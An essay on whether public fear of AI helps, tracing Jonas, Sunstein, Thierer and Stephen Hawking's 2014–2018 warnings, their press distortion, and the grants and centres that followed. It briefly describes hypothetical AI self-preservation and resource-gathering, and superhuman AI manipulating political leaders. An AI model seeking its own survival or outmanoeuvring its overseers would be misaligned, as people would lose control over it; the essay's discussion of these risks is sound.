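# Is Fear of AI Useful? Public Warnings from Stephen Hawking to 2026 and What They Changed

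## What it would mean for fear of AI to be productive

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that requires intelligence in people, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Since 2014, scientists, company founders and AI researchers have publicly warned that these systems could cause catastrophic harm. Many of them also expected large benefits. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought AI could be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The warnings have frightened some people and irritated others, and people still disagree about whether the fear helps.

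Part of the disagreement concerns AI itself. After the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled online about AI doomsday scenarios, Reddy (2017) argued in *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* that fear of a system turning on humans was baseless in the near term, because each AI system of the day could do only one task and a general one was possibly decades away. Reddy considered fear about jobs, autonomous weapons and privacy reasonable. General-purpose models have since made the first part of that argument outdated, but the disagreement has continued. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, still held that people who blindly believe those who say AI could kill us will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. So people must disagree about more than the state of the technology. They also disagree about what frightened people do,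 and quite often about what the word "fear" refers to.

In these arguments, frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard partly because developers train today's models on examples and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

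The worry is older than 2014. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

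### Fear, concern and alarm

Strictly speaking, fear is an emotion, which can include a racing heart, an urge to get away and repeated thoughts about the threat. Concern is a judgement about risk. Someone can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten without feeling afraid, or feel afraid of a danger that, on reflection, they think is remote. Alarm is a message to other people. Psychologists call it a fear appeal when it describes a threat to try to change beliefs or behaviour. The sender doesn't have to feel afraid, or even believe the message.

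People debating AI confuse fear as an emotion, a judgement about risk, and a message that raises alarm, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A survey in which most people say that AI worries them measures something between emotion and judgement, and it doesn't show that any particular message produced the worry. A researcher who publishes an estimate of extinction risk is stating a judgement, though newspapers may turn it into an alarm within a day. A critic who says that "fear" drives AI policy may mean that officials panicked or, very differently, that they read the risk assessments and agreed with them.

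Saying that people ought or ought not to be afraid is also ambiguous. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, distinguishes three kinds of reason. Fear may fit its object, unlike a child's fear of monsters under the bed. It may be expedient, meaning that it moves people closer to their goals. Or it may reflect well or badly on someone's character. When a scuba diver is in trouble, panic fits the danger but makes it harder to reach the surface safely.

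Fear of AI is productive if it helps. Whether the danger is real or exaggerated doesn't settle that, although a fear that doesn't fit the danger will sooner or later send effort to the wrong place. Ferguson borrows the idea of a counterproductivity critique from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. In such a critique, the critic grants that an emotion fits the situation but argues that people should hold it back because it makes things worse. Much criticism of AI warnings takes this form. One can reply that fear doesn't make things worse, or that it serves some other goal. One can also reply that usefulness shouldn't decide the matter. For example, a researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone might feel bound to tell the public whether or not telling them helps.

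### Fear as a way of finding out

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher who wrote about technology and ecology, made the best-known argument that people should deliberately consult their fears. He called this method the "heuristics of fear" in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The book had a marked influence on the German Green movement.

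Jonas argued that modern technology lets people affect more of the world, and further into the future, than they can predict. Earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and near consequences, so it offers little help. Moral feeling also falls short, because people readily fear for themselves and their children, but nobody they know will suffer what happens in two centuries. Jonas concluded that people have two preliminary duties: to work out and picture the distant effects of what they do, and then to let themselves be moved by that picture, since the fear will not arise by itself.

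Jonas emphasised fear rather than hope because he thought that people recognise evil faster than good and agree about it more readily. They seldom praise health, for example, until they have seen illness. On this view, a threat motivates people and also helps them discover what they value by showing them that they might lose it. Fear is therefore a "heuristic" in the older sense of an aid to discovery. Jonas did not claim that whatever people fear most deserves it most. In a line that Ferguson quotes, he wrote that fear is "surely not the last word in the search for goodness", though he considered it a very useful first word.

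A duty to feel something is an odd idea, but Ferguson, who uses Aristotle to interpret Jonas, thinks it makes sense if the duty is to direct one's imagination, which people can control. For example, a driver who once nearly crashed at an intersection can recall the scene when approaching it again and take more care. Aristotle also held that fear inclines people to deliberate, though he knew that strong emotion can make them mishear reason.

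Jonas drew a rule for decisions from this method, under the heading "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis". When the stakes are large enough, people should give the forecast of disaster more weight than the forecast of success. One of his reasons was that most attempts fail. Evolution can absorb countless failures because each is small, but a civilisation that stakes everything on one large step can't absorb any. Technical developments also gather momentum, which leaves less time and freedom to correct mistakes. Finally, people could lose their capacity to judge and choose, and Jonas thought no improvement on present life could outweigh that loss.

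Jonas based the rule on a prohibition against gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He thought a statesman may gamble a nation's survival to escape a terrible evil, but not to win a glorious future, and he counted technical progress as a gamble of the second kind. The rule covers only dangers of apocalyptic size that are forecast on serious grounds. People should treat such a catastrophe as if it were certain, however unlikely it is. Jonas had pollution, exhausted resources and genetic engineering in mind. If the people who warn about superintelligence are right, the rule fits it at least as well, since they describe one large step that has its own momentum and allows no second attempt.

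Ferguson finds that Jonas leaves several objections largely unanswered, and two of them matter a lot for AI. The first is that fear can paralyse, or turn into despair, fatigue or stubborn denial. Jonas could reply that fear only has to start the inquiry and can then give way to other motives, but he gives little guidance on how to bring that about. The second is political, since Jonas was willing to accept a temporary loss of freedom for survival and even raised the possibility of a "noble lie", Plato's term for a deception that rulers practise for the public good. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends him by reading these passages as warnings themselves, meant to get people to change willingly before a crisis forced them to. Even on that reading, anyone who believes that fear does good has a motive to exaggerate, and an audience that notices will discount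 the next warning.

### Probability and the price of caution

Frightened people disregard probability, according to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who regards this as a mistake. His paper *Probability Neglect* (2002) drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and on public reactions to abandoned hazardous-waste dumps. When a risk stirs strong emotion, people focus almost entirely on how bad the outcome would be, and their concern hardly varies even if the probability of harm varies a great deal. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) adds that people therefore exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures and overreact, both in private life and in politics.

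With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten chance of extinction amounts to roughly 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to roughly 8,000. It would be strange to respond to both risks with the same measures, but someone who attends only to the word "extinction" will do so. Counting future generations multiplies both figures by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio stops mattering only if one treats the loss as infinite, as Jonas did, and then any extinction scenario, however far-fetched, outweighs every finite good. Jonas tried to prevent this by demanding serious grounds for the forecast, but that seems to amount to a probability threshold, and he never said where it lies.

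In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) made probability neglect part of a general argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before science has established it. He lists four other habits of mind that work alongside probability neglect: people overrate risks that come easily to mind, dislike losses from the status quo, trust nature over human decisions, and overlook the new risks that intervening in a system creates within it. Politicians and interest groups exploit these habits to steer public attention.

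The more radical objection to the precautionary principle is that it makes no sense. Every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so Sunstein concludes in *Paralyzing Principle* that taking precautions against everything would forbid every step, "including no step at all". For example, continuing to train frontier models may produce a system that nobody can control, but halting may delay medical research or hand the lead to a less careful developer. If a serious possible harm is enough to rule an option out, both options are out. People who think the principle guides them have usually considered only one of the two risks, which tends to be the one they fear more.

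A defender of Jonas can answer part of this, because his rule about bad forecasts is much narrower than the principle Sunstein attacks. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) points out that the legal principle produces provisional measures, which regulators adjust as the science improves, whereas Jonas laid down an absolute duty towards the future because he assumed the uncertainty would never clear. Delayed medicines are a grave loss, but they do not end the species, so the rule can rank them below extinction and does not forbid everything. Sunstein also accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, and that precaution can spur people to attend to neglected problems. A critical review of his book in *America*, a Jesuit magazine, stresses the harm done by waiting. Against Sunstein, it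 cites more than 60,000 American deaths a year from industrial toxins, and the view that regulators should act before they fully understand how a pollutant does its damage.

This answer fails when there are existential risks on both sides. Superintelligence might save humanity from an engineered pandemic, or a halt in one country might make a reckless project elsewhere more likely to succeed. In either case, the ban on staking humanity forbids both going ahead and stopping, so the decision has to rest on probabilities. Much of the argument over AI policy is about this problem. One way to estimate the probabilities keeps part of Jonas's method. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which a decision-maker assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then reasons about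 the different ways humanity might escape. The decision-maker starts with the bad forecast, as Jonas wanted, and then makes estimates, which Sunstein would probably welcome.

### False alarms

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, has a different complaint, about what happens when whole societies become afraid of something new. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) starts from the basic form of a fear appeal: this situation is frightening, it will happen to you if you do A, so you shouldn't do A. Thierer applies this form to violent video games. Researchers dispute whether the games cause violence at all. A violent child's family, mental state and friendships may explain more than the games do, and children differ in how they react. Even if the games do some harm, it doesn't follow that the government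 should ban them, because parents can screen them or teach children about them.

When such appeals catch on, they produce what Thierer calls a technopanic, an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. Dime novels, comic books, films and music all provoked one. Threat inflation drives these panics. The term comes from foreign-policy studies and refers to attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer argues that technopanics create hostility among citizens and distrust of institutions, especially the press. Thierer also argues that they distract from more serious risks and lead to demands for control of information. Thierer favors resilience, which means letting people experiment, learn and cope, over rules that anticipate the harm.

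The argument is now made about AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and 2024 banner years for technopanics about AI, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thierer to support the view that the instinct to legislate more often than not outruns its justification. Some evidence supports them. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to a summary by Human-IST, a research institute at the University of Fribourg, it found a fragmented literature whose bold claims often lack support. That is evidence of weaknesses in the papers, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

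Critics also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) make a similar argument about other dangers. They take from the psychologist Elke Weber the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. A vivid story, such as that of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, may use up worry that people would otherwise direct at climate change, a duller threat. The argument depends on whether worry is really limited in this way, which is an empirical question.

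Thierer's record of past panics deserves respect, but it comes from technologies whose harms people could have repaired if they had proved real. A country that wrongly allowed comic books could have banned them later. Resilience means learning from mistakes, which requires people to come through them able to learn. Critics usually use "technopanic" to mean public alarm that exceeds the evidence of harm. An intense response may be proportionate, so anyone who uses the word has to look at that evidence first. Inferring that the AI warnings are false because earlier warnings about other things were false skips that step.

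### Judging a warning by what would have happened without it

A warning is productive if it leaves people better placed than they would have been without it. A true warning fails this standard if nobody can act on it, or if the reaction does more damage than it prevents. A warning can meet the standard without averting a disaster, for example by helping people understand a danger sooner or have an institution ready when it comes.

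Whether a warning meets the standard depends on how it affects attention, research funding, rules and developers' conduct. Attention is the easiest to observe but the least valuable by itself. Its value depends on whether the people who noticed the warning could act on it and how long their attention lasted. Research money counts for more, provided it funds work on the danger and doesn't simply relabel work already under way. Rules count only if they last and are enforced, because a law that a legislature repeals within a year or that nobody enforces shows only that politicians were nervous. Developers' conduct may matter most, because developers decide what to build and when to release it. Judging their conduct requires comparing what companies do with what they promised.

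The fifth is the harm warnings can do, which enthusiasts for warnings tend to leave out. Rules can delay useful products. Frightened people may give up, or stop believing experts when the predicted harm doesn't arrive on time. An established company may use public fear to obtain rules that burden its smaller rivals. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. A warning about a technology's power may even persuade someone to build it first.

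All five face the same difficulty because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Suppose a government founds an AI safety body a year after a famous warning. The warning may have caused it. But advances in AI may have prompted both the warning and the government's decision, in which case the government would have founded the body anyway. Thierer accuses people who blame video games for violence of mistaking sequence for cause. The same criticism applies to people who credit or blame warnings for whatever happened next.

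Outcomes are limited evidence of whether a warning was useful. If no catastrophe comes, the danger may never have existed, or warnings may have led people to prevent it. Jonas therefore thought it unjust to mock alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. His argument is fair up to a point, but accepted without limit, it would mean that no alarm could ever count as false. Warnings of extinction pose a further problem, because if they are right and people ignore them, nobody will be left to record that they were right.

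The remaining evidence is indirect and uneven in quality. Legislators and funders sometimes record why they acted, and a law that cites a warning is better evidence of its influence than a law that merely follows one. Timing helps when action comes soon after a warning, with no advance in the technology in between. Experimenters can show a warning to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't see it, but this only measures effects on opinions and small choices. People have had decades to learn how dangerous older technologies were, though those technologies differ from AI in ways that may matter. Companies' accounts of their own motives deserve the most suspicion, because a founder who claims to have acted out of fear of AI also has a product to sell.

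## Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2014 to 2018

Stephen Hawking, a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge who also wrote popular books about the universe, became probably the most famous person to warn about AI, though he was not an AI researcher. Between the spring of 2014 and his death in March 2018, he gave his warning in an article, several interviews and speeches, and an online question session. His last book, published after he died, repeated it. He varied the wording a little between versions, and press reports altered it much more.

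### How the famous sentence took shape

The first version came out while *Transcendence*, a film about superhuman machine intelligence, was in cinemas. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell and colleagues' *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) warned that dismissing superhuman machine intelligence as science fiction might be the worst mistake people ever made.

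They started with the nearest danger, weapons that choose and destroy their own targets, which armies were already considering. Later, AI might bring great wealth and great economic upheaval. Further ahead, a machine cleverer than people might repeatedly improve its own design, as I. J. Good had suggested in 1965, until it could out-invent researchers and manipulate political leaders. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

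Near the end of the article, Hawking and his co-authors asked for more research on how to influence the outcome of AI. They did not ask anyone to stop building it. They wrote that humanity was facing "potentially the best or worst thing" in its history, yet few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were seriously studying how to affect the result. They thought this was roughly like hearing that aliens would land in a few decades and just telling them to call on arrival.

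On 2 December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The interviewer had asked about AI because machine-learning experts from the firm SwiftKey had helped upgrade the system that Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, used to write and speak. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014), he called the primitive AI of the day very useful. But he feared a system that could match or surpass people, because it might redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held humans back.

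Hawking set out his view most carefully in October 2015, in answers to questions on the website Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) collected in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He agreed with a teacher who complained that journalists made him sound as if he believed in evil machines, and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". His example was an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. He adopted the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a very intelligent system would probably try to survive and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. He told readers to distrust anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive. He thought it "likely" to prove either the best or the worst event in human history, and concluded that there was "huge value in getting it right". He wanted people to start working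 out how to do that long before the first such system was switched on, because the work might take decades.

Hawking gave the famous version of his warning on 19 October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), he said the rise of powerful AI "will be either the best, or the worst ...", then added, "We do not yet know which."

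He used both sentences again in 2017, in a video for a technology conference in Beijing. Computerworld's *Stephen Hawking* (2017) reports that he also called himself an optimist at heart. That November he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst. His book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, put more weight on regulation, as de Haldevang (2018) noted in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, but otherwise said little that was new. Hawking had already used the main lines that The Washington Times (2018) quoted from it, that AI could develop a will in conflict with ours and that the risk is competence rather than malice.

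Hawking hedged less between 2014 and 2016. In 2014 he said AI was "potentially" the best or worst thing to happen to humanity, in 2015 that it was "likely" to be one or the other, and in 2016, in Cambridge, that it "will be". He offered no new argument for the change. Unlike the 2014 wording, the 2016 wording rules out AI that turns out moderately good or moderately bad. In Lisbon he went back to "could", but by then people were quoting the Cambridge version.

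### What the headlines left out

People often quote the Cambridge sentence without the words that follow it, "We do not yet know which." Leaving them out makes it sound much more like a prophecy. It also obscures the purpose of the speech, because Hawking said next that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014 because of this uncertainty.

Reports often also leave out the nearer dangers. Just before the famous sentence, Hawking listed autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and great disruption to the economy, and only then mentioned an AI with a will of its own. In a December 2016 *Guardian* article, quoted in domain-b's *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017), he predicted that AI would extend job losses deep into the middle classes. On Reddit he had written that machines could give everyone a life of leisure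 or leave most people poor, depending on whether their owners share the wealth, and that the trend so far was toward the second. Some reporters did include the list. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017), published in *Fortune*, mentioned both the weapons and the hope of ending disease.

Others did worse. After the Lisbon speech, Retail Customer Experience (2017) ran a short item headlined *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans*, although the item quotes him as saying that nobody can know whether AI will help people infinitely, ignore them or destroy them. Galeon (2017) quoted Hawking telling *Wired* that the genie was out of the bottle and that he feared AI might replace humans altogether, but left out the sentence between those two, in which he said that AI development needed to move forward with attention to the dangers. TechRadar's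 *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization* (2017) also had an alarming headline, but it reported that he was describing possibilities and had sounded as optimistic as cautious.

Hawking shares some of the blame with the press. He knew how reporters handled his words, since he told the teacher on Reddit that they often misrepresented people, but he kept using phrases that were easy to quote on their own.

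The cuts probably changed how the warning could affect readers. Psychologists who study fear appeals look for efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a threat and that one can help do it. In the 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors described a threat and proposed a response, and some of their readers were scientists or wealthy donors who could act on it. Someone who saw only a headline about the end of the human race learned about the threat but not the proposed response.

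### What follows if AI is the best or the worst thing

Hawking's "best or worst" works as an argument that reducing the chance of a bad outcome is worth more when the stakes are higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome is worth +100 units and a bad one −100. If research lowers the chance of the bad outcome by one percentage point, the good outcome becomes more likely by the same amount, and the expected value rises by 0.01 × 200 = 2 units. For a technology whose outcomes are worth only +5 and −5, the same reduction adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units.

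The gain is the same wherever p starts, so going from 60 per cent to 59 is worth as much as going from 2 per cent to 1. Hawking could therefore consistently say that he didn't know which outcome was coming and still conclude that there was huge value in getting it right. His argument doesn't require much fear, because someone who expects AI to go well has the same reason to fund the research as someone who expects a disaster, as long as both think the research would change the odds.

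The argument doesn't settle whether to build powerful AI at all, because that does depend on p, the chance of disaster. If leaving things as they are counts as zero, building AI is worth +80 units when p is 10 per cent and −20 when it is 60 per cent. The answer also depends on whether the best outcome is as good as the worst is bad. Someone who shares Hans Jonas's view that no improvement could outweigh the loss of humanity might value the disaster at −1,000, and building would then be worthwhile only if p were below about 9 per cent.

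Whether to slow down is another question. Suppose that a year's delay loses 3 units of benefit because cures and wealth arrive late. The delay is worthwhile only if people use the year to cut the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. Hawking estimated none of these quantities. He came closest to asking for a pause in Lisbon, where, according to Slashdot's *Hawking* (2017), he suggested that everyone might "stop for a moment" and think about maximising AI's benefit to society as well as its capability. He was not proposing a halt to development. Because he said nothing that would settle the matter, people who want to race ahead and people who want a moratorium can both quote him without distortion.

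### The possibility that AI is merely important

The calculation allows only two outcomes, but many people think something in between is more likely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are. In their view, AI may transform society, but it remains a tool that people can and should control, and controlling it doesn't require drastic policies. They think utopian and dystopian writers both make the mistake of treating AI almost as a separate species.

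Their reasons have a lot to do with speed. Narayanan separates the invention of AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for his talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A new method can appear quickly, but a hospital or a court needs much longer to change how it works, so even transformative effects unfold slowly. Slow change gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes both extremes less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

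A weaker form of Hawking's argument survives this objection. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI has extreme outcomes, worth +100 or −100, and a 90 per cent chance that its outcomes are worth +5 or −5. Research that raises the chance of the good outcome by one percentage point in either case now gains 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29 units. That is far less than the 2 units it would gain if extreme outcomes were certain, but nearly three times the 0.1 it would gain if AI were certain to be ordinary. If the chance of extreme outcomes is one in a thousand, the gain falls to about 0.102, and the extremes hardly matter. So the argument does need the probability that AI is the kind of technology that could turn out best or worst. Hawking didn't supply that probability, and according to Cass Sunstein, frightened people neglect it.

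*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan himself has since said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. He added this condition in a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, the event Hawking described to the BBC in 2014. Narayanan thinks people should take it seriously, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

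The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation motivated partly by the need for evidence on recursive self-improvement. They still expect people and organisations, more than AI capabilities, to determine how fast society changes, and they want defences against AI risk to centre on resilience, with alignment as one part. All of this is compatible with Hawking's "potentially" of 2014 but much harder to reconcile with his "will be" of 2016, and nothing he said justified the stronger wording.

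### The letter, the grants and the Cambridge centre

Money and institutions began to follow within a year of the 2014 article. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on AI's opportunities and challenges. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The meeting produced an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

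The letter was mild. It recommended expanded research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hawking with all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the head of the chip-maker Nvidia. Hawking later said that the letter was meant to inform the public without alarming it. Its restraint probably helps explain why people who disagreed so much about the danger all signed it.

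On 15 January Elon Musk, who would help found OpenAI at the end of that year, gave the institute $10 million for research. The institute granted about $6 million of it in a first round. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and 37 projects won funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. It described the round as the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

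Some of the funded teams worked on systems that learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour, one studied how AI could explain its decisions, and another looked at AI's economic effects. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control received $136,000, and $1.5 million went towards a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Not all of this work was about extinction, but the money did fund research on the neglected problem that the 2014 article had described, including a project on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

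Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some of the projects were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere, and that the research might prove useless. It also saw some risk that the extra attention would lead to counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected grants like this to make such regulation less likely.

The Cambridge centre was larger and more durable. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust granted £10 million (about $15 million) for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that the money would last ten years and fund about ten postdoctoral jobs, so that good people could expect lasting careers in the field. The centre worked on trust, transparency and the regulation of autonomous weapons as well as the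 long-term questions.

### How much of this was Hawking's doing

Hawking thought he had made a difference, though the record supports a smaller claim. At the opening he recalled the 2014 appeal and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"

Much work on the risks of AI was under way before Hawking spoke. The article named four institutes that already worked on these questions, and Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The open letter cited a panel on AI's long-term future that AAAI, an association of AI researchers, had convened in 2008–09. When Google bought DeepMind early in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same dangers that reached many of the same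 people. The technology was also improving, which made everyone's warnings easier to take seriously.

The donors' reasons also suggest that Hawking did not prompt the gifts. Musk had been calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat on his own. He credited AI researchers when he announced his gift, and *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. The Leverhulme money came in response to the Trust's own call for "bold, disruptive thinking". The University of Cambridge (2015) quoted Hawking in its announcement, but staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had developed the proposal. His name may have helped it, but no document shows that either gift depended on him.

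His effect on public attention is much clearer. Reporters called people who had worked on the question for longer only after Hawking spoke out. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had warned in 1967 that the dangers of very intelligent machines were serious and that many people should think about them in advance. In December 2014 a writer for The Conversation quoted that forgotten passage in a reply to Hawking, and was glad that someone so high-profile and credible had raised the subject. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, told the news agency AFP that she was pleased a "hard" scientist had spoken out, because she had been making the same point for years.

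### Whether a physicist's fame was a reason to listen

Some admirers treated Hawking's intellect as reason enough to heed him, with little attention to whether he knew the subject. According to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), Paddy Cosgrave, who ran the Web Summit, called him one of the great minds of the generation and said that "when he speaks we all should listen". The Washington Times told readers inclined to laugh at the book's warnings that many people had considered Hawking the smartest man in the world. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) questioned whether his fame was substituting for deep knowledge, and cited the science writer Michael Brooks, who had found the book's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic".

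Brooks had a point. Hawking's arguments came mostly from other people, as he usually acknowledged. But as a physicist, he was well qualified to judge the 2014 article's claim that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. That makes superhuman AI possible in principle, but doesn't tell us when someone will build it or how it will behave. Hawking had little expertise on those questions, although his co-author Russell had more. Unlike many who issued warnings later, Hawking had no AI company to promote. His fame was a fair reason to examine his warnings, though not enough reason to believe them.

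Many experts who considered the warning were unimpressed. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, collected their reactions for AFP in the week of the BBC interview. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and philosopher in Paris, called the warning over the top and said that Hawking had no data to support it. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades off, beyond his lifetime. Bostrom agreed that the threat wasn't immediate, but expected significant existential risks when machines overtook people.

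Ganascia was right that there was no data in 2014. No very capable general system existed to test, so Hawking was reasoning from principles. The forecasts of many decades or more now look wrong. General-purpose models write software, prove theorems and do part of the work of AI research, so a date that Cohn placed beyond his lifetime no longer seems remote. Hawking advised trusting nobody who claimed to know the timing. That advice has held up better than his critics' confidence or the old habit of always predicting AI within 15 to 25 years, which Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong had mocked.

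Other replies differed from Hawking's warning more in mood than in substance. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College, gave the BBC a short introduction to AI to go with its coverage, and Ingram, writing for the college, counted him among the many academics who were less pessimistic than Hawking. Yet Shanahan signed the open letter a month later and went on to lead Imperial's branch of the Leverhulme Centre. He wanted the research without sharing Hawking's gloom, as the calculation with p would predict. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he was betting on a good outcome. But he added that people couldn't know whether a superior machine would help them infinitely, sideline them or destroy them, and by 2017 Hawking was saying the same thing in almost identical words.

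The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, was more hostile. It gave an annual "Luddite Award" to what it considered the worst anti-technology idea. In January 2016 the award went to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, naming Hawking and Musk as examples. The alarmists had won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten nominees, who also included campaigners against killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2016) predicted that panic would discourage investment and so hold back progress. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and erode support for research, though he also observed that hardly anyone was investing more in AI than Musk. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the awards dumb and argued that not all innovation is good.

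The prediction failed. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2016, and so have the systems' abilities. There is little sign that either would have grown faster without Hawking's warnings, though the warnings may have done harm in other ways.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the objection that people still repeat. In a February 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on them productively yet. In 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs.

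Part of Ng's criticism does not apply to Hawking. Ng repeatedly focused on whether machines would become sentient or evil, but Hawking had said on Reddit that competence was enough to make AI dangerous. He did invite the misunderstanding by speaking of AI with "a will of its own." Hawking also addressed jobs. If his warnings drew attention away from them, it was mainly because readers saw only the headlines.

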